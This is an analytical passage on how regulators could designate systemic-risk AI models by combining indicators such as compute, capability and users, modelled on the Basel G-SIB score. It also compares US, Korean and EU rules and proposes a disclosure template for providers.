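| (b) Data | Fair: specialised data can make a small model dangerous, but quality has no unit | Good: the developer chooses most of it before training | Poor: developers guard their data | Fair: the content adds something, the size very little |
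| (c) Training compute | Fair: 0.83–0.91 with hazardous knowledge in Ren and colleagues' sample, but it ranks GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 | Good: developers can estimate it in advance | Poor: Epoch AI has high-precision figures for only nine of 33 models | Fair: useful until test results arrive |
| (d) Modalities | Fair: biological sequences matter, most others hardly do | Good: mostly a design decision | Good: users can try them | Good: they can point to specialised models that general tests miss |
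| (e) General benchmarks | Fair: 0.81–0.88 with hazardous knowledge, but about 0.10 with safe behaviour in Sehwag and colleagues' tests | Poor: they need a trained model | Good: anyone with access can repeat a public test | Good: they reflect better training methods, which compute misses |
| (e) Hazard tests | Fair to good: they test the danger itself, but Hong and colleagues found much less practical help than computer tests suggest | Poor: they need a trained model | Fair: testers need access without safeguards | Good: open models lag further in hacking than in general capability |
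| (f) Business users | Poor: one customer may serve millions of people or none | Poor: the count starts after release | Poor: only the provider has the records | Good: training figures can't reveal it |
| (g) End-users | Fair: the number limits how far a bias can spread, but not what a thief or private user could do | Poor: the count starts after release | Poor: hosts hold the records, and counting methods lead to disputes | Good: training figures can't reveal it |

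## Ways of combining several indicators

No criterion in Annex XIII does well on all four tests, so a regulator has good reason to combine several. The regulator may designate different models from the same figures, depending on how it combines them.

### Four rules

- *One threshold* designates every model that reaches a set value on a single indicator, as the AI Act's presumption does at 10²⁵ FLOP. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an American bill that likewise relied on compute alone, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.
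- *A weighted sum* multiplies each indicator by a weight, adds the results and designates every model whose total reaches a cut-off. The Basel score works this way.
- *Either/or* gives each indicator its own cut-off and designates a model that reaches any one of them.
- *A filter followed by closer assessment* uses an inexpensive indicator to pick out models, which the regulator then examines before deciding. Heim and Koessler recommend using training compute as the filter.

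### Three models under the four rules

Suppose a regulator uses three indicators with equal weights and, like the Basel Committee, measures each model's share of the total for a sample of models:

score = 10,000 × (compute share + capability share + user share) ÷ 3

| Invented model | Compute | Capability | Users | Score (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 20% | 50% | 3,667 |
| Q | 1% | 18% | 1% | 667 |
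| R | 0.1% | 5% | 30% | 1,170 |

With a cut-off of 1,000 points, the regulator designates P and R but not Q, although Q is nearly as capable as P. Designers of composite indices call this compensation, meaning that low values on some indicators cancel out a high value on another. Q would need 28% of the sample's capability to reach 1,000 points, far more than P has, and P is the most capable of the three. Capability also has little influence on the result because it varies less between these models than the other two indicators do. It accounts for only 67 of the 3,000 points that separate P from Q.

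The other rules need their own cut-offs. The table uses 10% for compute, 15% for capability and 20% for users, and a lower compute cut-off of 0.5% for the filter.

| Rule | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold (compute) | Designated | Missed | Missed |
| Weighted sum | Designated | Missed | Designated |
| Either/or | Designated | Designated | Designated |
| Filter (compute), then assessment | Assessed | Assessed | Never assessed |

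Moving the single threshold to another indicator doesn't solve the problem. A capability threshold would cover P and Q but miss R, and a threshold on the number of users would cover P and R but miss Q.

Under the filter, the regulator examines Q more closely and can designate it if its capabilities include hacking or virology. If Q is merely good at mathematics, the regulator can decline to designate it, which none of the other rules allows. R used too little compute to be examined. A second filter based on the number of users could lead the regulator to examine R, but only after its release.

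Filtering models before assessing them also creates two chances to miss a dangerous one. If 90% of dangerous models pass the filter and the assessment identifies 90% of those, the regulator designates 81% of all dangerous models. The filter should therefore let models through when in doubt, since letting a harmless one through only leads to an unnecessary assessment.

The either/or rule looks best in this table, but it has the opposite weakness to the weighted sum, because it misses models that fall just short of every cut-off. It would miss a model with 9% of the compute, 14% of the capability and 19% of the users, even though that model's weighted sum would be 1,400, higher than R's.

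A regulator can also choose something in between. One option is to square the shares before averaging them and then take the square root, which gives high values more influence:

score = 10,000 × √((compute² + capability² + users²) ÷ 3)

Q now scores 1,042 and passes the cut-off, R scores 1,756, and the model just below all three cut-offs scores 1,458. Raising the shares to higher powers brings the result closer to the highest single share, which is an either/or rule with the same cut-off for every indicator. But the formula would be harder to explain to a developer than a plain average, and nothing about AI risk suggests that squares are the right choice.

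### Harms that add up and harms that don't

Adding indicator scores makes sense for banks because the total damage from a collapse is the sum of several losses. Creditors lose money, the bank's forced sales push prices down and its customers can't make payments, all in the same weeks. If each category of the Basel score is roughly proportional to one of these kinds of damage, a weighted sum is the right way to combine the categories. A bank that is fairly important in every category may then do more harm by collapsing than one that dominates a single activity.

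Capability and reach are more like separate routes to harm. A model that can design a pathogen could enable one person to cause a disaster, even if it has only a few hundred users. A biased chatbot with 100 million users could shift public opinion even if it is no more capable than older models. The absence of one danger doesn't reduce the other, so there is no reason to let Q's few users offset its capability.

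Some harms depend on both capability and reach. The number of people who misuse a capable model depends partly on how many can get it, and the effect of a persuasive model is the average shift in opinion multiplied by the number of users. For harms like these, the indicators should be multiplied, so a value near zero does make the result small. Multiplying the shares and taking the cube root gives 262 points for Q and 247 for R, so both would fall far short of designation under a rule based on the product. Such a rule is a poor way to designate models when a few determined people could do most of the damage, though the product may describe the expected harm from ordinary misuse.

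The argument against summing the indicators therefore depends on which harms the regulator wants to prevent, and it is strongest for rare catastrophes. For widespread, moderate harms, a model that is fairly capable and fairly popular may well deserve more attention than one that is extremely capable or extremely popular but not both.

### Weights, scales and double counting

Different weights could fix the sum in this example. Q reaches 1,000 points if capability has 53% of the weight and the other two indicators share the rest equally, but R then drops to about 973 and is not designated. Weights of 15% for compute, 55% for capability and 30% for users would cover all three models, with scores of 3,200, 1,035 and 1,177. But someone who picks weights this way has already decided which models to designate, and the formula only makes that decision look objective.

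The weights in the Joint Research Centre's capability score came from principal component analysis, which bases them on how results vary together, not on how much danger each result indicates.

The scale of each indicator can matter as much as its weight. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 took about 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, so DeepSeek-V3 would hardly count if compute were measured as a share of total FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the two figures are 26.7 and 24.5, and the larger is only 9% higher. Capability scores have no natural zero, which makes their ratios arbitrary. Claude Fable 5.2's 174 points on Epoch AI's index are 1.16 times GPT-5's 150. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the order and the gaps would stay the same, but the ratio would rise to 1.48. Shares of a total therefore make much less sense for benchmark scores than for euros or users.

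Double counting distorts a sum further. Suppose the regulator adds parameters and training data to the three indicators, and each model has the same share of both as it has of compute. With five equal weights, P scores 3,800, Q 440 and R 706, so R now escapes designation as well. The models have not changed, but training scale now has 60% of the weight instead of a third.

The Basel Committee limits this problem by grouping indicators into categories with fixed weights. If the regulator put parameters, data and compute into one category and averaged them first, the scores would go back to their original values. However, grouping works only if the categories measure different things, and in the Basel score, interconnectedness is close to a second measure of size.

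An either/or rule doesn't weight its indicators, so adding one that always agrees with the first doesn't change the result. But other additions can increase the share of harmless models wrongly flagged. If each indicator wrongly flags 5% of harmless models and their errors are independent, three indicators together flag 14% and seven flag 30%. As the list grows, the rule would soon designate much of the market.

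### The case for fewer indicators

Bank regulators argued about the same problem after the financial crisis. In Kwak's (2012) summary, one side held that simple rules are easier to monitor and harder to game, and the other that a complicated world needs complicated rules.

The best-known case for simplicity is *The dog and the frisbee*, a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) published. A dog can catch a frisbee by following a simple rule, without knowing any physics. Bank rules, by contrast, had become more complex. The second Basel accord had 347 pages, about ten times as many as the first, and the third had 616.

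Haldane and Madouros tested two measures of a bank's capital. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, while the risk-weighted ratio gives safer assets less weight in that total. A bank with €5 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 5%, but if its assets count as only €40 billion after risk weighting, its risk-weighted ratio is 12.5%. Of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 later failed or needed government help. These 37 banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the other banks', a statistically significant difference, but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

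The result reversed for about 8,500 mostly small American banks, 442 of which had failed since 2007. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros offered two explanations: complex measures may work better in a simpler environment, or the minimum leverage ratio that American banks already had to meet may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

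They then used the small banks to compare one indicator with several. A standard model combines capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. When they estimated its weights from a random sample of 100 banks and predicted failures among the rest, it did worse than any of the five indicators alone, and worse than assuming the average failure rate for every bank. With a sample of 1,000 banks, it did better than the average rate but still worse than liquidity alone. Using more indicators had improved the fit to past failures, but with a small sample much of that fit was to chance variation.

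This is strong evidence against estimating the weights of an AI index from a handful of incidents, but much weaker evidence against using several indicators at all. The weights that failed were estimated from too little data, whereas the Basel score's weights are fixed and equal. The tests also concerned a bank's likelihood of failing, which the Basel score excludes by design. And Haldane's simple rules were part of a larger proposal, which, according to Rehm in *U.K.'s Haldane*, offered banks simpler rules and lighter oversight in exchange for structural reform of the industry.

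### A decision tree for banks

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014) continued the research behind the speech with a larger dataset, and found in *Taking uncertainty seriously* that a short decision tree could predict bank failure about as well as standard regressions that use more information. The 2021 version covers 116 large banks in 25 countries, and 42 of those banks failed between 2007 and 2009.

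Aikman and colleagues first tested eleven indicators one by one. For each, they looked for the cut-off that gave the lowest value of

loss = 0.5 × (share of surviving banks flagged − share of failed banks flagged)

A perfect indicator would score −0.5, and a useless one 0. The leverage ratio, with a cut-off of 4.15%, scored −0.20, which means it flagged failed banks 40 percentage points more often than survivors. The risk-weighted ratio scored −0.11, and a complex measure of stable funding scored −0.07. The two other indicators that scored −0.20 were also simple: a leverage ratio based on share prices, and the amount of wholesale funding.

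The tree then asks up to four questions about a bank in a fixed order:

1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If so, flag the bank.
2. Is the market value of its shares below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If so, flag it.
3. Is its wholesale funding below $177 billion? If so, pass it.
4. Are its retail loans less than 1.4 times its retail deposits? If so, pass it. Otherwise, flag it.

The decision tree flags UBS at the first question because the bank's leverage ratio is 1.7%, and no later answer can remove the flag. The tree thus prevents good results on some indicators from offsetting a bad one where its designers considered that dangerous. Failing either of the first two questions is enough for a flag, while a bank that passes both is flagged only if it has a lot of wholesale funding *and* a high ratio of loans to deposits. A regulator could use the same structure for AI models by putting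 a hazard test first, so that a model that failed it would be flagged however few users it had. A tree also handles missing data better than a regression does, which would be useful because many developers keep their compute figures secret.

Aikman and colleagues chose the cut-offs and tested the individual indicators on the same banks, so the indicators look better than they would on other banks. They call the tree an illustration and expect supervisors to add their own judgement. They also warn that indicators that perform poorly alone may still help in combination, and that the next crisis may be different.

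One of their findings supports the objection that a simple rule can become less effective over time. The leverage ratio predicted bank failure less well in the United States, where regulators already restricted leverage. An indicator may lose some of its value once companies have a reason to manage it, and if a rule relies on only that indicator, no other can make up for the loss.

### Compute and company size in American law

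American lawmakers have mostly combined compute with developer size. Unlike the four rules above, this one requires both conditions to hold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of them must publish certain information about each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

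New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, now uses the same two figures. The version the legislature passed in 2025 instead used a developer's spending on compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in compute, which would have closed one of the gaps in a plain compute threshold.

A federal draft from June 2026 largely copied the state laws' definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It added a minimum revenue for the lower tier too, as ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* explains. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that followed in July, added spending on AI development as a third condition.

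| Law or bill | Training compute | Size of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, fuller duties | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in a year |
| June 2026 federal draft, lower tier | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million in a year |
| June 2026 federal draft, upper tier | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in a year |
| FRONTIER Act (July), large developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
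| FRONTIER Act (July), very large developer | More than 10²⁶ | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion |

Duties in the July bill increase with the developer's size, rather like Basel's buckets. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model. Large developers must also publish a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit, and very large ones must let a licensed outside organisation assess them continuously, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026). The government could issue an emergency order against any developer above the compute threshold, whatever its size.

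Company size is a reasonable guide to who can afford such duties. Representative Scott Franklin, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, praised the bill for focusing on a handful of companies. But revenue is a weak indicator of how much harm a company's models could do. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no customers could train a model as dangerous as any competitor's but would not count as a large developer under SB 53 or the July bill. Requiring both conditions also misses more dangerous models than requiring either one alone. If 80% of dangerous models meet the compute condition and 80% meet the revenue condition, independently of each other, only 64% meet both.

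Few small companies can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the size conditions currently exempt few of the developers that cross the compute threshold. As chips get cheaper, the size conditions will exempt more of them.

The July bill would let the regulator raise the bill's thresholds but never lower them. The regulator would have to take better algorithms into account, although these are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold. The bill also counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so a developer spending just under $1 billion could become subject to extra duties by spending more on safety.

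Congress has not passed any of this. The July bill went to committee as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it without Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count the revised version among three serious federal bills on frontier AI as of 4 December, none of which would override stronger state laws. The July text would have overridden such laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

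### South Korea's conditions

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, combines a compute threshold with criteria that require judgement, rather than with company size. Under its enforcement decree, the safety duties for advanced systems apply only if a system meets three conditions: training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, state-of-the-art technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training compute was five times the threshold, but that alone would not make it subject to these duties.

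In effect, this filters models by a compute threshold ten times the EU's, then assesses the remaining ones more closely. The other two conditions can only exempt harmless models above that threshold, so a dangerous model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would not be designated. The EU does the reverse below its own threshold, where the Commission may designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria.

The same Korean law imposes a much lighter duty on companies that meet any one of three criteria. A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in the country. Flagging a company by mistake does little harm here, so a rule that flags companies easily is sensible.

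### Designating developers instead of models

The American laws still start from a model's compute, even though many of their duties apply to the company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), propose starting from the company, for example from how much it spends on AI research and development. A developer's security, testing and internal use of models affect the danger from all its models, including those it never releases. Spending also remains as good a measure of a company's size when reinforcement learning or distillation makes training compute a worse measure of capability.

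Bank supervisors apply the Basel score to the whole banking group, so a bank can't lower its score by moving business into a subsidiary. The July bill similarly combines the revenue and spending of affiliated companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, another of the three federal bills, would go further by embedding government evaluators inside AI companies.

Designating developers would solve the problem of model Q if the same company made P and Q. The company would be designated for its size, its duties would cover Q, and nobody would need to calculate Q's score. If Q came from a university spin-off with forty employees, a rule based on spending would miss it, as the weighted sum did. The rule would also not cover copies of an open model that other people had altered, since the original developer no longer controls them. Specialised biology models are a likely example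 of both problems, because a small team can train one cheaply and publish it for anyone to adapt.

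## Reporting, auditing and publishing the indicators

Every way of combining indicators depends on figures that banks or AI developers report themselves. Outsiders can trace a bank's figures from its reporting form to the published list of G-SIBs, but only the developer and the regulator see most of the corresponding figures for AI models.

### The Basel template

Banks report on an Excel template with a single data worksheet. The Basel Committee's January 2026 instructions give each line a code, such as GSIB1229 for Level 3 assets. The code stays the same even if the line moves to another row, so researchers can follow one item over many years.

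The template catches simple mistakes. It rejects text in a number cell and, on most lines, negative amounts. A bank that enters zero must also mark it as a "confirmed zero", which distinguishes a bank with no such business from one that forgot to answer. If a component is missing, the template doesn't calculate the indicator. Banks must label any estimates and explain how they made them.

The bank sends the completed template to its national supervisor, never directly to the Basel Committee. According to the Committee, national authorities validate the data and must estimate any figures that a bank doesn't provide. They then send the raw data to the Committee's staff, who treat it as confidential.

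Banks with total exposures above €200 billion must publish the thirteen indicators, normally within four months of the end of their financial year. Each November the Committee publishes the sample totals, the cut-off and the bucket thresholds. The European Banking Authority's *End-2024 G-SII disclosure exercise* (2025) also charts the figures for banks in the EU.

### From line 12.a to bucket 3

BNP Paribas rose to bucket 3 in the 2026 list. Its *Disclosure for G-SIIs indicators as of 31 December 2025* (2026) contains the completed template, so anyone can trace how the bank's Level 3 assets affected the result.

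1. On line 12.a, the bank reported Level 3 assets of 38,779,630 thousand euros, or about €38.8 billion. It submitted the template on 27 March 2026 and published it on 30 April.
2. In November, the Basel Committee published a sample total of €753 billion for the same line.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second and multiplying by 10,000 gives an indicator score of 515.
4. Level 3 assets have a weight of one fifteenth, so they add 34.3 points to the total.

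The same calculation for the other twelve indicators gives the bank's full score.

| Category | Category score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 260.2 | 52.0 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 588.2 | 117.6 |
| Interconnectedness | 289.5 | 57.9 |
| Substitutability | 247.4 | 49.5 |
| Complexity | 424.8 | 85.0 |
| Total | | 362.0 |

A score of 362 falls in bucket 3, where the FSB placed the bank, according to 第一财经. An outsider with a spreadsheet can therefore reproduce the official result without requesting any data.

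The template also shows that a bank's score and bucket can depend on how a country is defined. Some of its extra lines treat the European banking union, whose members share a system for winding up banks, as a single country. With those figures and unchanged sample totals, BNP Paribas would score about 302 and fall into bucket 2. In May 2026 the Basel Committee agreed to consult on whether to write this treatment into the method. Outsiders can't recalculate adjustments that supervisors make by judgement.

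### Unaudited figures and corrections

Published figures can be wrong. ING's *Global systemically important banks indicators* describes its figures as unaudited. CaixaBank's *End-2025 G-SIB Assessment Exercise* labels two kinds of lending commitment with weights of 0% and 50%, where the current template has 10% and 40%. The subtotal of €624.4 billion matches the template's weights exactly, so only the labels are wrong. CaixaBank also lists €4.2 billion of payments in New Zealand dollars on the line where BNP Paribas reports Swedish krona. That amount is negligible beside CaixaBank's total payments of €3.1 trillion, and the bank's score is only about 32.

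Supervisors review the data between June and August, so the final figures may differ from those that banks published in the spring. The Basel Committee says the differences have typically been too small to change any bank's bucket. But a correction affects every bank's score because it changes the sample total. If BNP Paribas had overstated its Level 3 assets by €10 billion, correcting the error would lower its score by 8.5 points and raise the score of a competitor with €40 billion of such assets by about half a point.

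The Committee's page now gives total exposures at the end of 2024 as €111,282 billion, which is €1,000 billion less than the total in the earlier worked example. With the lower figure, the hypothetical bank's score rises by 0.3 points and still rounds to 251.

For the latest exercise, banks had until 31 July 2026 to submit restated figures. If a bank amends its data after the deadline, the Committee asks it to keep the figures used in the official calculation public. Otherwise, a later correction could make an old designation impossible to check.

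### The American form

American bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets report the same kinds of data to the Federal Reserve every quarter on form FR Y-15, the Systemic Risk Report. A senior officer must attest to the report's accuracy. The form also covers short-term wholesale funding, which the Federal Reserve needs for its second score. Most of the data are public.

Quarterly reports make window dressing easier to notice. The Basel template now collects month-end values and daily averages for the same reason. Suppose a bank holds €50 trillion of OTC derivatives at the end of each month from January to November and €40 trillion at the end of December. Its month-end average is €49.2 trillion, and using the average instead of the December figure would add about 8 points to its score.

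### What AI providers must report

Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission, and that period can start before a model crosses the compute threshold, as soon as the provider learns that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines expect providers to estimate the compute before they start a large pre-training run. The Commission can therefore learn about a model months before it exists, whereas bank supervisors receive a balance sheet after the date it describes.

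The public learns far less, because the Commission must protect trade secrets in its list of systemic-risk models and doesn't have to publish the figures behind each entry. Even a complete list would resemble a list of G-SIBs published without the indicators or sample totals.

The closest AI counterpart to the Basel template is the Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Signatories record in it the model's parameter count, training compute, training time, energy consumption, modalities and information about the training data. They keep the form up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Companies that build products on the model also receive some of the information. The Code encourages providers to consider publishing the information but doesn't require them to.

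Providers therefore already collect much of what Annex XIII calls for. The form is much weaker on user numbers and on test results that outsiders could compare.

### Two ways to count training compute

The Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model's architecture and counts the operations that training requires. For most language models, this comes down to the formula C = 6ND. The other starts from the hardware:

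C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (in the other formula, it is the number of parameters), L is the training time in seconds, H is a chip's maximum speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed that the chips achieved.

Meta published enough information about Llama 3.1 405B to try both methods. It reported 30.84 million hours of use on H100 chips, which is N × L expressed in hours. Multiplying by 3,600 gives 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format that Meta used, and Meta reported that the chips achieved between 38% and 43% of this speed. At 40%, the estimate is

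C = (1.11 × 10¹¹) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The architecture-based estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the hardware-based one is about 16% higher. The reported hours may include work that the simple formula leaves out, such as restarting after failures.

A provider can use any method it judges accurate to within 30%. The difference between the two Llama estimates is well inside that margin, and both are far above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Near the threshold, the margin could determine whether a provider notifies the Commission. If a provider honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵.

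A mistake in the hardware method can easily exceed the margin. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. A provider that trained in 16-bit format but used the 8-bit speed in the formula would roughly double its estimate, unless it also halved the utilisation. A regulator checking the result needs the number format and the utilisation records as well as the final figure.

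### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests, each titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, concludes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk.

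The requests also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't tell Euractiv which companies had received them. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that the Commission hasn't published the full list. Outsiders therefore can't use the extra questions to work out which providers the AI Office considers to have systemic-risk models.

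The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect or misleading information. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which could be especially useful for figures such as training compute, because a company's engineers can check them and outsiders usually can't.

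Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to documents is not enough, because providers still decide what counts as relevant and how to describe it. She gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI counted refusals of dangerous tasks as successes, assuming the model could have done them. This is cautious, but another provider might count refusals as failures, and the two providers' scores would then differ even if their models were equally capable. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, run by the regulator, in which providers would have to record such choices.

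虎嗅网 points to a gap that better reporting forms wouldn't close. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so whether a provider must carry out all the duties for a model it keeps for internal use is open to interpretation. Several of the models in recent incidents were still in testing.

### What outsiders can infer

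Without disclosure, the chance of checking an indicator depends mostly on whether the developer has published the model's parameters.

| Indicator | How an outsider can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Count them in an open model | Closed models, where price and speed give only hints |
| Data | Divide compute by six times the parameters | The quality and content of the data, even if both inputs are correct |
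| Training compute | Estimate it from architecture, hardware or benchmark results | Often a factor of two or more for closed models |
| Benchmark results | Repeat the test | Small differences in settings, and whether the provider has changed the model since |
| Users | Look for company statements or reports under other laws | Which model each user reached, and how many use it through other companies' products |

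Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores, which were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, show how far outsiders can get. Suppose that factor corresponds to one standard deviation and that the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. The chance that a model with estimated compute E really exceeds the threshold is then

chance = Φ(ln(E ÷ 10²⁵) ÷ ln 2.2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

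| Estimated compute (FLOP) | Chance that the true figure exceeds 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 70% |
| 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 92% |
| 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Over 99% |

The chance of error is 30% at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI's overestimate for Qwen-2.5 72B isn't surprising. An outside estimate can show that the largest models qualify, but it can't show whether a model near the threshold does, and it would be weak evidence against a provider that had failed to notify the Commission.

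Information about hardware has similar limits. Suppose journalists establish that a company trained a model on 100,000 H100 chips, but not for how long or how efficiently. If training took 60 to 120 days at 30% to 45% of the chips' maximum speed, it used between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This whole threefold range is far above the EU threshold. With 5,000 chips, the range would be 7.7 × 10²⁴ to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the journalists couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold.

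### Trade secrets, security and recalculation

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these figures secret. A competitor that knows a model's training compute and number of active parameters can work out how much data the developer used, and so learn something about the training recipe. Detailed results from tests of how well models can help with biological weapons might also show a thief which model is most worth stealing, or which tasks it does best.

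Secrecy also has drawbacks. Benoit and colleagues could measure the distortions in the Basel score only because the banks' figures were public. A provider that can't see how the Commission classified its competitors can't show that the Commission treated it unfairly. And if the public can't check a list, it has to trust a regulator that depends on information from the companies it regulates.

One compromise is for the Commission to publish compute and parameters only as ranges. If the upper limit of each range were three times the lower one, a competitor could determine the amount of training data only to within a factor of nine. Readers could still see whether a model had crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, as long as one range ended and the next began there. For hazard tests, the Commission could similarly publish whether a model reached the cut-off but keep the individual answers confidential.

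This works for rules with a separate cut-off for each indicator, because a reader only needs to know which side of each cut-off a model is on. It would work badly for a weighted sum like the Basel score, where small differences in several indicators can change the result. A regulator that chooses a weighted sum must therefore either publish more exact figures or accept that nobody else can check its decisions.

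Ranges do not show whether the underlying figures are true. To check them, the AI Office could compare a provider's compute figure with its chip records and repeat a sample of its tests. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, which could make such checks much easier. The Basel Committee also relies on confidential checks of this kind. Outsiders can repeat the Committee's calculation, but only supervisors can demand the records behind a bank's figures.

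### An AI template

An AI version of the Basel template could contain these lines:

| Line | What the provider enters | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | The pre-training run and every model derived from it | All of it |
| Training compute | FLOP for pre-training, later training and synthetic data, with the method and margin of error | A range for the total |
| Parameters | Total and active | A range, or exact figures for open models |
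| Data | Tokens processed, number of passes through the data, and any specialised content such as biological sequences | The kinds of specialised content |
| Modalities | Every kind of input and output | All of it |
| General benchmarks | Scores, test versions, tools, and the amount of inference allowed | All of it |
| Hazard tests | Results without safeguards, who ran the tests, and how they counted refusals | Whether the model reached each cut-off |
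| Users | Monthly users and business customers for each type of access | Rounded totals |
| Availability | Internal use, access through a service, or downloadable parameters | All of it |

Several of Basel's rules would be useful here. Permanent codes would let researchers compare models across years. Providers would label estimates and mark tests they hadn't run as missing, because entering zero would make a model that nobody had tested for hacking look like one that had failed every hacking task. The Commission would also publish each cut-off and the reference model's results, and keep the figures behind every past decision available.

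Basel's yearly timetable would be much too slow for AI models. Providers could fill in the compute, data and modality lines of the form when training starts, add test results before release, and report user numbers afterwards. They would have to update the form when further training made a model substantially more capable, even if that training used little compute.

The template would be most useful if it also covered models below the designation threshold. CaixaBank has to publish all thirteen indicators although its score is only a quarter of the 130 points needed for designation. Similarly, the EU could require a shorter form from providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The form would give the Commission comparable figures for models that the compute threshold misses, without subjecting their providers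 to the duties for systemic-risk models.
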